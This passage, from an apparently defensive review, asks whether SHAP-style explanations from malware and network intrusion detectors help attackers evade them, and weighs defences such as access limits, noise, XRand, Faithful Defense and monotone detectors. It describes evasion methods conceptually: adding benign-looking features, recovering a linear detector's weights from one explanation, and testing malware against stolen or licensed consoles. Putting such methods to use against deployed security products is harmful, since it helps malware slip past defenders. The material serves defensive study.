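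An attacker may also do better by switching to an unfamiliar attack than by disguising a familiar one. Moderate changes hid about 5% of familiar attacks from the transformer, but it missed 77% of attacks from families left out of its training data. Attackers can't always switch, because different attacks achieve different things. The results also varied widely between families. All four detectors caught all or nearly all flows from one unfamiliar family, probably because it resembled one in the training data.

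## How could attackers obtain attributions, and how much would that add?

Most of the researchers who ran these experiments had the detector, or a stand-in for it, on their own computers and could compute attributions at will. A real attacker has to find a way to obtain them. Some methods take more effort than others, and a defender can block only some of them.

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, sort these options into five routes. They reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations to copy a model, to find out whether a record was in its training data, or to reconstruct private information. They argue that calling attackers "black-box" or "white-box" hides too much, because a service can keep its model secret and still return a detailed explanation with every answer. So they treat how an attacker gets explanations as a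 separate matter from what the attacker knows about the model:

- The target releases the explanation to whoever submits the input.
- The attacker derives the explanation, either from the target's outputs or from a substitute model.
- The attacker obtains an explanation made for someone else, which that person shared, leaked or had stolen.
- The attacker has privileged access, of the kind that people who train or debug the model have.
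- The defender publishes a global explanation, such as a simple model that imitates the real one.

The survey doesn't cover evasion, but the ways it describes of obtaining explanations still apply, because they don't depend on what the attacker does with the explanation. Some are less useful for evasion than for spying, however. A stolen explanation can violate someone's privacy on its own. Oksuz and colleagues describe experiments by Luo and colleagues, who reconstructed customers' private inputs from Shapley values produced with Google, Microsoft and IBM services. A malware author learns much less from an explanation of somebody else's file, unless the two files resemble each other. An explanation of the author's own malware would be more useful, but it sits in the alert queue of an organisation that has already detected that malware.

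A service that explains its verdict on any file would be more convenient for an attacker, who could choose the file and resubmit it after each change. But every submission would give the defender a copy of the malware to study.

### Access through a security console

Organisations manage security products through a console, where analysts read alerts and change settings. If the console displays attributions, an attacker who logs in with a stolen account can see them too.

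In *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning*, Drew, Brautbar and colleagues (2026), who work at the security company CrowdStrike, describe how intruders misuse its platform. An intruder might trick a customer's employee into giving up a login, then open the console and turn off particular detections. Others look for weaknesses in the product or test whether their techniques work against it.

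The researchers built a system to catch this. It starts from actions that an intruder could abuse, such as dismissing an alert, and adds the user's browser, network address and employer, and any open security tickets. An isolation forest then discards ordinary events and keeps those that a few random splits of the data can separate from the rest. The system combines its anomaly score with risk factors that experts ranked from good to extremely bad, and sends the highest-scoring cases to investigators.

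The system caught 11 of 28 known cases of abuse (39%) from a three-month period, while the existing rules caught one. The system also raised 30% fewer alerts per month. CrowdStrike reports a 35% increase in coverage, meaning 35 percentage points, but with so few cases the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 56 points. The researchers also tuned the system on the same data they used to test it.

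A five-month trial on live data is better evidence. Investigators confirmed abuse in 23 of the 173 alerts they reviewed from the new system (13.3%), compared with 71 of 1,925 from the rules (3.7%). The rules had not raised a high or critical alert for 19 of those 23 cases. But the system missed 17 of the 28 known cases in the first test, so an intruder with a stolen account has a reasonable chance of going undetected for a while.

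CrowdStrike's investigators see the ten largest SHAP values for each case, which helped them find the causes of false alarms. These attributions explain the company's abuse-detection system and go to its own staff, so an intruder in a customer's account wouldn't normally see them. Drew and colleagues also left some features out of their paper so that attackers couldn't use them to evade the system. They evidently think a list of features would help an attacker even without attributions.

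According to *Top Tier Target*, published by the security company SentinelOne in April 2025, criminals buy, rent and steal access to security consoles, and some offer employees $20,000 or more for inside help. Others sell a service that lets customers test their malware against several products without exposing it to the vendors. Leaked messages from the ransomware group Black Basta show its members testing against products from SentinelOne, CrowdStrike and at least two other vendors before launching attacks. A group called Nitrogen impersonates real companies and buys genuine licences from resellers that don't check their customers carefully.

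Privileged access is also a realistic worry. SentinelOne linked about 360 fake identities and more than 1,000 applications for jobs at the company to North Korean IT workers. Some applied to join its threat intelligence team. The company doesn't claim that they were seeking access to its detectors, but an impostor hired to maintain one could compute any attribution, regardless of what the product showed customers.

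Attributions may not add much for an intruder who has already reached a console. Someone with administrator rights can switch off the detector instead of evading it. Attributions would matter more to an intruder whose account can only read alerts, or to one who wants to use the same malware against other customers later. A criminal with a genuine licence for the detector can privately test one version of the malware after another until one evades detection. Attributions might shorten that search, but it may succeed without them.

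Neither company reports that attackers obtained feature attributions. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because vendors seldom discuss attacks on themselves. Uren (2025), in *Security Vendors Are Constantly Being Attacked*, could not recall an earlier case of a security company publicly describing the range of threats against it in such detail. (SentinelOne sponsors the company that publishes Uren's newsletter, which he discloses.)

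### Two products that revealed too much

There are two well-documented cases in which a security product's outputs reportedly helped researchers evade it. The outputs were not attributions in either case.

The first involved CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network. In 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber found a way to make it classify most malware as benign. PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection* reproduces the case record from MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to the record, the product's detailed logs leaked information about how it scored a file's reputation and combined its models.

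The researchers reported that their bypass worked on about 85% of the malicious files they tried, and Cylance got 50% in its own tests. Both figures come from *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. Three days after learning of the problem, Cylance issued a fix that included removing the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT/CC expected the remaining features to be enough for attackers to evade detection, and warned that the researchers' way of recovering features would probably work on other products. The notice doesn't mention the logs, so it's hard to judge how much they contributed.

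The second case involved Proofpoint, whose email filter wrote spam scores into message headers. Researchers collected the scores, trained a copy of the scoring model, and studied the copy to learn which emails would get favourable scores. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records that they then got past the live system.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) treats the problem as minor, rating its severity at 3.7 out of 10. The company pointed out that the leaked number was an intermediate score that the product doesn't use directly to block spam, and that the model has no role in detecting malware. Most customers also used a newer model, which is harder to copy from a batch of old scores because it updates continuously and differently for each recipient. Proofpoint had an interest in playing the problem down, but these are specific reasons why a copy of one component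 might not help an attacker much.

Both outputs had a legitimate purpose. Proofpoint notes that customers used the headers to see scoring results in their other systems. The Proofpoint case also suggests that hiding attributions may not solve the problem, since the researchers started with only the scores and worked out what drove them.

### Attributions that attackers compute themselves

Oksuz and colleagues stress that attackers can still derive explanations themselves after a defender stops releasing them. They give two examples from image classification. Yan and colleagues found that when the target supplied no explanations, attackers who derived their own kept part of the advantage that explanations give in copying a model. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to produce stand-in explanations for a target that offered none, and these improved their reconstructions of private images.

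Attackers can do the same with a malware or network detector. Okada and colleagues used the target's scores, which takes many queries, and Rosenberg and colleagues used a substitute model, which takes training data. Neither method needs the defender's cooperation.

Released explanations could still help this attacker by making the substitute more accurate. The simplest case is a detector whose score is a weighted sum of its features:

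$$f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

If the baseline is a single input $x'$, the attribution of feature $i$ is $\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - x'_i)$. An attacker who knows the baseline and their own file's features can therefore recover the weight of every feature whose value differs from the baseline:

$$w_i = \frac{\phi_i}{x_i - x'_i}$$

For the additive detector invented earlier, with the score $1 + 3A + 2B + C$, one explanation of a program with all three features gives the weights 3, 2 and 1. Subtracting their sum from the program's score of 7 leaves the constant, 1, so the attacker has a perfect copy after a single query. With scores alone, the attacker would need four queries, one for each unknown number. For a weighted sum of 2,568 features, the number in EMBER2024, the attacker would need one query with explanations and 2,569 with scores alone.

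Real detectors are rarely weighted sums, and the reduction in queries shrinks as models become more complicated. Oksuz and colleagues describe experiments by Milli and colleagues on image classifiers. A copy of a small network reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, or 1,000 that returned only labels. For two larger networks, gradients reduced the number of queries roughly tenfold. Gradients also reveal more than the attributions an analyst would normally see.

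An earlier attack by Oksuz and other researchers is closer to the situation here. It used LIME and SHAP to choose which inputs to query next. It closely copied a simple medical classifier with 100 queries, but complicated decision trees needed larger and more varied data. The method failed on images, where a single pixel's attribution carries little information. Malware detectors with thousands of features and many trees are probably among the harder cases. Counterfactuals may be more dangerous, because Kuppa and Le-Khac copied security models better with them than with predictions alone.

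None of this work measured evasion, and a more accurate substitute may not increase it much. Rosenberg and colleagues' least accurate substitute lowered the evasion rate with SHAP by only about three percentage points. If a mediocre substitute is nearly as good as an accurate one for choosing what to change, released explanations that improve the substitute would help the attacker little.

### Defining uplift

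A formula makes the definition of uplift precise. Let $R$ be the evasion rate of an attack $a$, $o$ the detector's ordinary output (a verdict or a score), $e$ the explanation, $K$ everything else the attacker knows and has, and $Q$ the number of queries the attacker can make. Uplift is then

$$U(K,Q) = \max_a R(a \mid o, e, K, Q) \; - \; \max_a R(a \mid o, K, Q)$$

The maximum in each term picks out the best available attack.

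Oksuz and colleagues propose almost the same formula for privacy attacks, but they keep the attack fixed and vary only whether it receives the explanation. This measures what the explanation contributes to one particular method. Comparing the best attack with explanations to the best attack without them is closer to what a defender needs to know, because real attackers can switch methods when a product stops showing attributions. The two measures can differ considerably. A fixed attack can do worse with an explanation than without one if it relies on an attribution that points to the wrong feature. When the best attacks are compared, uplift can't be negative, because an attacker can always ignore the explanation.

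For a given detector, uplift also depends on how many tries attackers get. In the earlier case, only one feature in 100 clears the alert on its own. If the attribution always identifies that feature, an attacker with the attribution succeeds on the first try. An attacker who tests features in random order has a $k/100$ chance of succeeding within $k$ tries. The uplift is therefore 99 percentage points if attackers get one try, 50 points if they get 50, and zero if they get 100.

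The attacker's other resources matter just as much. If a substitute model narrows the candidates to five features, the uplift falls to 80 percentage points for one try and to zero for five. Attributions leaked by a product could therefore be very useful to an amateur with one stolen account but add nothing for a group that already rents time on a testing service.

When a service returns a Kernel SHAP explanation, the attacker makes one request, but the service runs the detector many times. An attacker who computes the same explanation from outside has to make all of those queries. Oksuz and colleagues recommend reporting both the number of requests and the number of detector runs. For evasion, the number of requests matters most, because a defender can see and limit them.

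### What the experiments compared

The table shows where the attributions in the main evasion experiments came from, what access the attacker had, and what each attack was compared with.

| Experiment | Source of the attributions | Attacker's access | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demetrio and colleagues | Target network | Internals | None |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Substitute network | Target's verdicts | Random ranking |
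| Aryal and colleagues | Target network | Internals | Other parts of the same section |
| Mangiacapre and colleagues | Target network | Internals | Up to three random inputs |
| Okada and colleagues | Target's scores | Scores | None |
| Chung and Han | Target or substitute | Internals of the explained network | Attacks on all features |
| Sánchez Collado | Target | Complete knowledge | All other pairs of features |

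In every row, the researchers computed the attributions themselves. None of them compared two otherwise equally equipped attackers, only one of whom had an explanation released by a product. The experiments therefore show what attackers can do with attributions, but not how much a defender helps them by releasing attributions.

The attack by Rosenberg and colleagues is the closest to a realistic one. The defender could not have stopped it by withholding information, so its evasion rate is the baseline for an attacker without released explanations. Released explanations would add uplift only if an attacker who had them evaded detection more often than that.

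SHAP's rankings contain information about the detector, since they beat choosing at random or choosing whichever part of a section comes first. But the attackers in Aryal and colleagues' and Mangiacapre and colleagues' experiments had access to the network's internals, so they may already have had this information without SHAP.

One comparison from malware research used a stronger baseline than random choice. According to Nadeem and colleagues, Severi and colleagues' poisoning attack succeeded up to three times as often with SHAP as with a greedy algorithm that didn't use explanations. However, the attack poisoned training data instead of evading detection, and the attackers again computed the attributions themselves.

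In a study of privacy attacks, Liu and colleagues used explanations to work out which images had been in a model's training data, and did much better than older attacks. But a version of their attack without explanations also improved substantially on the older ones, so some of the gain had come from their new way of querying the model. Similarly, if an evasion attack combines SHAP with a new search procedure and is reported with a single success rate, some of its success could easily be due to the search procedure.

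Yan and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, in which the attacker trained a copy of an image classifier using either its predictions alone or its predictions and explanations. The explanations improved the copy's accuracy by up to 1.25 and 1.53 percentage points on two easy datasets, and by up to 9.25 and 7.45 points on two harder ones. So matched comparisons are practical, and their results can vary considerably between targets. I expect at least that much variation between detectors, given how much the tree ensembles and neural networks in Zaro's tests differed in their resistance to attack.

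### An experiment that would measure uplift

Oksuz and colleagues call for a benchmark that keeps the task and the attacker's knowledge fixed and varies only what the target returns. A version for evasion would run four attacks on the same malicious files, against the same detector, with the same permitted changes and the same number of queries:

1. The first attacker sees only the detector's ordinary output.
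2. The second also has a substitute model and can compute attributions on it.
3. The third has everything the second has, plus the attributions that the product displays.
4. The fourth has the same as the third, except that the experimenters have shuffled the displayed values among the features.

The uplift is the third attacker's evasion rate minus the higher of the first two attackers' rates. The fourth attacker uses shuffled attributions as a check. If they work as well as real ones, the success comes from how the attack searches, not from information in the explanation.

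The experimenters should display attributions as a real product does, because an analyst who sees ten named features has less information than a researcher with exact values for all 2,568. They should also repeat the comparison with different query limits and plot the evasion rate against the limit, since a single limit could make the uplift look enormous or negligible. They should count only altered files that still work.

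If people choose among the high-ranking features, as in the attacks by Rosenberg and colleagues and by Okada and colleagues, they shouldn't know whether the attributions they are given are real or shuffled. If they know, they may try harder with the real ones.

The experiment would also have to be larger than most so far. If the evasion rate were 35% without released attributions and 40% with them, detecting the difference reliably (80% power at the 5% significance level) would take about 1,500 files per attack if each attack got different files, and usually fewer if all the attacks shared the same ones. With 100 different files per attack, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 points either way, so the experiment would probably miss a real five-point increase.

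## How can explanations reveal less to attackers and still serve analysts?

Nobody has measured how much released explanations help attackers, so defenders have to decide what to show without knowing the size of the risk. They can't stop attackers from generating explanations from a substitute model, but they can keep the product's explanations from adding much to what attackers can work out themselves.

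Defenders can restrict who sees an explanation, when and how often they see it, or how much detail it contains. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no single defence covers all five routes by which attackers get explanations, so a defender would normally combine several.

### Access by role, logging and short retention

The simplest option is to leave the explanation unchanged and limit who can read it. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends showing explanations only to authorised users, with the amount of detail depending on what each user needs to know. In one example, a developer can see explanations for artificial inputs that simulate a particular error, but not for real production data. A SOC could similarly show analysts only the attributions for alerts in their own queue, and forensic staff only those for their own cases.

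Restricting access mainly protects explanations that the defender made for someone else and that an attacker might steal. Against such theft, Oksuz and colleagues list logins for stored reports, minimal permissions, encryption, audit logs and limits on how long an organisation keeps the reports. Minimal permissions reduce the number of employees whose access an attacker could misuse. Deleting reports sooner reduces how much an intruder can collect in one break-in. At 200 alerts a day, a year of stored attributions covers 73,000 alerts, and two weeks covers 2,800.

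An intruder using an analyst's stolen account can still see whatever that analyst sees. Logs help only if somebody notices the intrusion, and CrowdStrike's abuse-detection system missed most of the known cases in its first test. Access control has been recommended, but nobody appears to have measured its effect on attacks that use explanations.

Restricting access to attributions hinders analysts little if their permissions match their work. Deleting attributions soon after they are produced is a bigger problem for investigators, but an organisation could reduce it by keeping the attributions for open cases and deleting the rest.

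CrowdStrike's abuse-detection system gives different readers different levels of detail. The examples published by Drew and colleagues contain entries such as "interesting event 15", while the company's investigators can look up which action each number refers to. An outsider would learn much less from a leaked explanation in that form than from one that named the actions.

### Limits on repeated queries

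A service can limit how many files each account submits, or flag accounts whose queries look like an attempt to copy the detector. This slows attackers who repeatedly alter and resubmit a file, and hinders those who compute attributions from the target's scores, as Okada and colleagues did.

Oksuz and colleagues describe the evidence, which comes from model copying, as partial or indirect. Query budgets can slow copying, but Aïvodji and colleagues point out that copying a model with counterfactuals may take so few queries that it looks like ordinary use. An attacker can also spread the queries over several accounts. If the detector runs on the attacker's own computer, the vendor may have no way to count queries.

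Query limits also do less against attackers who have explanations. In the earlier example with 100 features, an attacker limited to ten tries would have a 10% chance of success without the attribution, but would still succeed on the first try with it. The limit makes the explanation more useful to the attacker, who can no longer rely on trial and error instead. A defender who limits queries therefore has more reason to restrict explanations too, perhaps with a separate and much lower limit on requests that return an explanation.

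Analysts rarely need dozens of explanations for versions of the same file, except during an outbreak, when the same malware may set off alerts on hundreds of machines at once. A crude limit on explanations would cut analysts off just when they are busiest, so the product should group those alerts and explain them together.

### Delayed release

A product could show the verdict immediately and the explanation a day later. An attacker who needs ten rounds of changing a file and reading the new explanation would then take ten days, giving the defender time to study the submitted files and update the detector.

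However, a delay holds up an attacker who needs only one explanation by just a day. In Mangiacapre and colleagues' experiment, the feature ranking from one set of 100 flows also worked on 100 others, so an old explanation can be good enough for a new attack. Delay helps most if the vendor retrains the detector often enough for explanations to go out of date. Nobody seems to have tested delay as a defense against evasion.

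Delayed explanations are a problem almost entirely for front-line analysts, who have to decide about an alert within minutes. Developers and forensic investigators can usually wait. Delay therefore makes little sense inside a SOC but could suit a public scanning service whose users include strangers.

### Grouping features into behaviours

The product can add up the attributions of related features and show one total for each group. In the invented network alert, the number of machines contacted contributed +0.46, the share of connections without a reply +0.21 and the average connection length +0.19. The grouped explanation would be:

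| Behaviour | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Resembles a scan of the network | +0.86 |
| Time of day | −0.05 |

The analyst can still do the most useful check, whether the computer runs the inventory software. The attacker presumably knew about the scan already and doesn't learn which of the three measurements to change first. Grouping may also correct some errors that Mohseni and colleagues found in SHAP values for related features. Developers would still need the ungrouped values.

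CrowdStrike's investigators already get something similar. Drew and colleagues give them a risk score for each source of data, such as the user's browser or network address, so they know where to begin. The investigators also see individual risk factors and SHAP values, so the trial doesn't show whether the grouped scores would be enough on their own.

The best measurements of coarser explanations come from image classifiers. In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) studied membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a record was in a model's training data. They computed SHAP values for patches of an image, and using fewer patches leaked less but made the explanations somewhat worse. After they tuned the number and shape of the patches, the attack identified 0.29% of the training images on one dataset, down from 28.83%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

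That result may not carry over to evasion, because a group of features can be more useful to a human attacker than the individual features. A large attribution on one of EMBER's hashed slots is hard to interpret, but an attacker who sees a label such as "hides its own code" can guess what to work on. In Rosenberg and colleagues' attack, a person chose which features to change and might have preferred readable groups. Grouping is probably more effective at stopping an attacker from copying the detector, because copying requires exact numbers.

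### Showing only the top few features, without values

Another option is to list the features that raised the score most, say the top five, without their numbers. This works well against the algebraic attack on a detector that computes a weighted sum. One full explanation of the additive detector revealed its weights of 3, 2 and 1, but a ranked list would show only that A counts for more than B, and B for more than C.

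Showing only the top features works less well against evasion, because those are the ones the attacker wants. In Mangiacapre and colleagues' experiment, changing the top-ranked input alone was nearly always enough. Shuffling the list helps somewhat. If only one of 100 features clears the alert when changed, and it appears in a shuffled list of five, the attacker needs three tries on average. The attacker would need one try if a ranked list put that feature first, and about 50 with no list. But an attacker who collects many shuffled lists can recover much of the ranking by counting how often each feature appears.

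The analyst can no longer see whether one feature dominates or several contribute equally. The list may also become less stable. Ben Hmida and colleagues tested a related change that removes weak attributions but keeps the values of the strong ones. On its own, it reduced membership leakage almost to zero for two explanation methods. But it made the explanations more sensitive to small changes in the input, by 114% for one method and 65% for the other. This is probably because small changes can push features near the cut-off above or below it. Two nearly identical alerts could therefore show an analyst different lists.

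### Adding noise

A defender can also alter attributions at random. *Explainer-guided Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Binary Code Similarity Detection Models* (2025) describes an attack on software that compares compiled programs. It suggests making explanations less precise as a defence but doesn't test the idea.

Adding fresh noise to each explanation is weak protection, because an attacker can request the same explanation repeatedly and average the results. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $n$ results has an error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so 100 requests reduce the error to about a tenth of what it is for one.

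Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *XRand*, designed noise that averaging can't remove. They considered an online malware detector that returns a SHAP explanation with each verdict. The attacker adds up the explanations of many files to find the features that most strongly make a file look benign, then uses those features in a poisoning attack like that of Severi and colleagues. XRand disguises the top $k$ features in this total. It either leaves each one in place or swaps it with one of the next $\tau$ features, favoring swaps that distort the explanations less. It does this once and then adjusts every individual explanation to fit the altered ranking, so repeated queries don't help the attacker.

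The guarantee comes from local differential privacy. For any two possible rankings $w$ and $w'$ and any output $z$, the randomising procedure $M$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(w) = z] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(w') = z]$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that the output reveals little about the true ranking. If the defender divides $\varepsilon$ equally among the top $k$ features, the formulas in the paper imply that each feature keeps its place with a probability of at most

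$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon/k}}{e^{\varepsilon/k} + \tau}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, $k = 10$ and $\tau = 50$, XRand has about a 2% chance of keeping each of the top ten features. It therefore replaces nearly all of them, which is a much bigger change than "noise" suggests.

It worked against the poisoning attack. When the attacker supplied 1% of the training data, the share of malware that the hidden pattern disguised fell from 77.8% to 10.2% for the EMBER trees at $\varepsilon = 1$. For a neural network trained on the same data, the share was 5.3% at $\varepsilon = 10$.

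Nguyen and colleagues also report that the explanations stayed faithful, but their test could easily miss damage that matters to an analyst. They erased the top 20% of features, about 470 of EMBER's 2,351, and measured how much the detector's output changed. Swapping features within the top 60 would hardly change which 470 were erased, but it could completely change the ten that an analyst sees.

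XRand would also need changes to hinder evasion. The experiments disguised features that make files look benign, which are useful to an attacker who can only add to a program. They left largely intact the features that make files look malicious, which are useful to an attacker who can remove or alter parts of a program. The attacker in this study also relied entirely on the product's explanations, so XRand would not help against one who computes attributions on a substitute model.

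Ben Hmida and colleagues combined noise with capping extreme attributions and removing weak ones. They report that membership leakage fell by 46.5% to 95% across 15 explanation methods, while usefulness fell by at most 3.3% on average. They protected some of these methods only by changing the settings.

They measured usefulness by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, so the 3.3% doesn't measure how well an analyst could use the result. They had dropped an accuracy measure that gave inconsistent values across methods. An explanation that was the same for every file would get a perfect score. In one test, noise alone appeared to make explanations 85% to 88% less sensitive, which they attribute to the noise masking the effect of small input changes.

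Noise can also fail to provide any protection. Oksuz and colleagues describe an experiment on image classifiers by Yan and colleagues, in which a simple alteration of the explanations changed the accuracy of the attacker's copy by at most 0.65 percentage points. If noise ranks a feature too highly, an analyst may investigate something irrelevant. Anyone using noise needs to test it against the attack they are worried about and with the analysts who will read the explanations.

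### Faithful Defense

Adding noise can make an explanation false. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) propose Faithful Defense, a method that hides part of a model's reasoning while keeping every explanation true. They designed it for organisations such as lenders, which may have to explain why they refused someone credit but don't want competitors to copy their models.

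The method works on models made of rules. Each rule is a list of conditions, and the model gives a positive verdict (such as "reject this application") if an input meets every condition in at least one rule. The obvious way to explain a verdict is to show the rule that the input matched, but a rule may cover a large share of all possible inputs, and anyone who reads it learns the verdict for all of them.

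Faithful Defense therefore adds conditions. Let $r$ be the set of conditions in the matched rule. An explanation $E$ is faithful if it contains all of them:

$$r \subseteq E$$

The added conditions must also be true of the input. Any other input that meets every condition in $E$ also meets those in $r$, so the model gives it the same verdict. The explanation can omit other rules that the input matched, and Zhong and colleagues would attach a notice that there may be other reasons for the verdict.

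Among the faithful explanations, the method looks for the one that covers the fewest cases in the training data. If $\operatorname{supp}(E)$ is the number of training cases that meet every condition in $E$, and the defender allows at most $l$ added conditions, the problem is

$$\min_{E \supseteq r} \operatorname{supp}(E) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |E| - |r| \le l$$

Each added condition excludes some of the cases that match the rule, so the method looks for a few conditions that together exclude as many as possible. Finding the best set can take a lot of computation. A greedy version adds the condition that excludes the most remaining cases, then repeats. It always excludes at least 63% as many cases as the best set would, and it usually took less than 0.1 seconds. If an earlier explanation also fits a new input, the method reuses it, so the attacker learns nothing new from the explanation.

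#### Tests against three attackers

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three sets of credit data, with 10,459, 1,000 and 480 applications. Each attacker could make 2,000 queries to train a copy of the model, and chose them in one of three ways:

- The first attacker picked random inputs that no earlier explanation covered.
- The second also avoided those regions, but used active learning, which selects the inputs whose labels should teach the copy most.
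- The third counted how often each feature appeared in the explanations, then moved one of the most frequent features just past the limit stated in an explanation.

The third attacker was usually the most effective. Against all three, the explanations from Faithful Defense covered fewer positive cases than either the plain rules or the rules with randomly chosen extra conditions. On the two larger datasets, the attackers' copies also usually made more mistakes, and were sometimes about as inaccurate as copies made without explanations. The benefit was less clear on the smallest dataset.

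In some tests against the third attacker, Faithful Defense protected the model at least as well as LIME for the first 1,000 queries, then slightly worse. The attacker can build true explanations directly into the copy, but LIME's are sometimes false. When Zhong and colleagues used LIME's explanations alone to predict the model's verdicts, the false positive rate was between 3.33% and 19.78%. For Faithful Defense, the rate is zero by definition.

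#### What would it do against evasion?

Suppose a malware detector flags every program with property A. Of the 1,000 training files with A, 600 also have C and 40 also have B. A flagged program has all three properties. If the defender allows one added condition, the method adds B, because "A and B" covers only 40 training files.

The explanation "A and B" is true of this program, and the detector flags every program that has both, but an attacker who removes only B is still caught. The plain rule would have let the attacker succeed on the first try. The longer explanation reduces that chance to one in two, and three added conditions reduce it to one in four, which is still far better for the attacker than guessing among 100 features.

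The protection also weakens if the attacker can request another explanation. A program without B still triggers an alert, and the new explanation has to include A but can't include B. If it is "A and C", the attacker can identify A by comparing the two explanations. Reusing the old explanation doesn't prevent this, because the program no longer has B. Adding more conditions or limiting how many explanations each account receives would slow the comparison.

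The analyst may also wrongly think that B helped trigger the alert. The method chose B because it is rare among programs with A, so B may well be the most striking condition in the explanation. An analyst who finds an innocent reason for B might dismiss the alert, although the detector would have raised it without B. The product could warn that some conditions may not have been necessary, which would help the analyst without telling the attacker which ones to ignore. Developers should see the rule the detector actually used.

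These arguments concern a hypothetical detector, because Zhong and colleagues designed their method to protect rule models from being copied, not to protect malware detectors from evasion. Most detectors described so far are tree ensembles or neural networks, which have no single matched rule to extend. In principle, a defender could add conditions to the minimal sets of feature values that Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani computed for 5G alerts, but nobody seems to have tried this.

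The method also cannot protect SHAP values. Zhong and colleagues left Shapley-based explanations out of their comparison because they show which features matter but not how the model combines them. They also decided against telling applicants what to change to get a different decision, because this would reveal which features the model uses. A counterfactual explanation of a malware alert would likewise reveal which features the detector uses.

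### Protecting the score doesn't protect the explanation

Oksuz and colleagues conclude that a product that releases both a score and an explanation has to protect both. They base this on a test by Liu and colleagues of MemGuard, a defence against membership inference that alters a model's confidence scores but not its explanations. Attacks that used the explanations still ranked a random training record above a random record from outside the training data 87% to 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This finding concerns membership inference, not evasion.

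A similar problem arises for evasion, though, because SHAP values add up to the score minus the baseline. Suppose the product hides the score of the invented network alert but shows all four attributions. Adding them to the baseline gives the hidden score. Even without the baseline, an attacker could compare the sums for two versions of an attack and see which had the lower score. Hiding the score makes sense only if the product also withholds some of the values or rounds them heavily.

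Protecting the explanation doesn't protect the score either, as the Proofpoint case showed.

### Which routes does each option close?

Most of the options make it harder for attackers to exploit explanations in a particular way, but don't prevent it. They also can't retract a global explanation once it's published, so the vendor has to decide beforehand how much detail to include.

| Option | Routes it closes or narrows | Routes it leaves open | Evidence |
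|---|---|---|---|
| Access by role, logging, short retention | Explanations made for others; some privileged access | Stolen accounts with the right role; substitute models | Recommendations only |
| Limits on repeated queries | Repeated requests for explanations; attributions computed from the target's scores | Attacks with few queries or many accounts; stolen explanations; substitute models | Indirect, from model copying |
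| Delayed release | Quick cycles of changing a file and reading its new explanation | Patient attackers; stolen explanations; substitute models | None found |
| Grouped features | Exact values in released or stolen explanations | Readable hints about what to change; privileged access; substitute models | Membership inference on images |
| Top few features, no values | Weights and scores recovered from released or stolen explanations | The names of the most useful features; privileged access; substitute models | Membership inference on images, for a related method |
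| Noise | Rankings pooled from many released or stolen explanations | Features the noise doesn't cover; privileged access; substitute models | Poisoning of malware detectors; membership inference on images |
| Faithful Defense | Full rules in released or stolen explanations | Comparison of several explanations; privileged access; substitute models | Copying of credit models |

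## Can a detector be built so that knowing its reasons helps an attacker less?

Restricting explanations can't stop an attacker who computes attributions on a substitute model. A more lasting remedy would be a detector that is hard to evade even when the attacker knows which features it relies on.

### Secrecy or robustness?

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude from their attack that advocates of more interpretable malware detectors should weigh the benefits against greater vulnerability to evasion. But in 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out a principle of security engineering, that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key. By that standard, if attackers can evade a detector once they know which features it relies on, the detector itself is flawed, and hiding the explanation only delays them.

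Rosenberg and colleagues are right that an explanation contains information an attacker can use. No detector withstands every change an attacker might make, so delaying an attacker can be worthwhile. A detector also has no equivalent of a cryptographic key, which an organisation can replace in seconds if it leaks. The detector's secrets are its learned weights, and a retrained version will probably rely on many of the same features.

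The attack itself supports Kerckhoffs, though. Its explanations came from a substitute, so making the target harder to interpret wouldn't have stopped it.

The definition of uplift also favours working on the detector, because a difference between two evasion rates can't exceed the higher one:

$$U(K,Q) \le \max_a R(a \mid o, e, K, Q)$$

If the best attack with an explanation evades detection 2% of the time, the explanation adds at most 2 percentage points. For the random forest in Zaro's tests, which was almost impossible to evade with moderate changes, the limit is 0.2 percentage points. An explanation also adds little when a detector is so weak that nearly every attack succeeds without one, so a small gain alone doesn't show that a detector is good.

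### Monotone detectors

Many attacks add harmless content to a malicious program and leave the rest alone, because removing something may break it. Suppose an invented detector has the score

$$f = 1 + 3A + 2B - 2D$$

and raises an alert at 5 or more. D is a property common in benign software. A malicious program with A and B scores 6. If the attacker adds D, the score falls to 4 and the alert clears, although the program still does everything it did before.

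A monotone detector prevents this because its score never falls when a feature is added or increases. It can't give D a negative weight. If D's weight is zero, the program scores 6 with or without D. Removing A would still work, since it lowers the score to 3.

Monotonicity also limits what an attacker can learn from an explanation. Adding a feature never lowers the score, so every Shapley value is zero or positive if the baseline has none of the features. The attacker can't use explanations to find benign-looking features worth adding, because none exist, but the attributions still suggest which features to remove.

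Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, set out what the guarantee requires. Let $x(P)$ be the feature list of a program $P$, and let $P'$ be the attacker's altered version. If none of the attacker's changes can lower a feature, and $f$ is monotone, then

$$x(P) \le x(P') \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(x(P)) \le f(x(P'))$$

A detected program therefore stays detected however much the attacker adds. This guarantee suits malware better than one that covers only small changes, because nobody looks at a program's bytes and an attacker can add megabytes. But both conditions have to hold. A feature that measures the share of a file taken up by one byte value falls when the attacker adds other bytes, so a monotone detector that uses it can miss the altered file.

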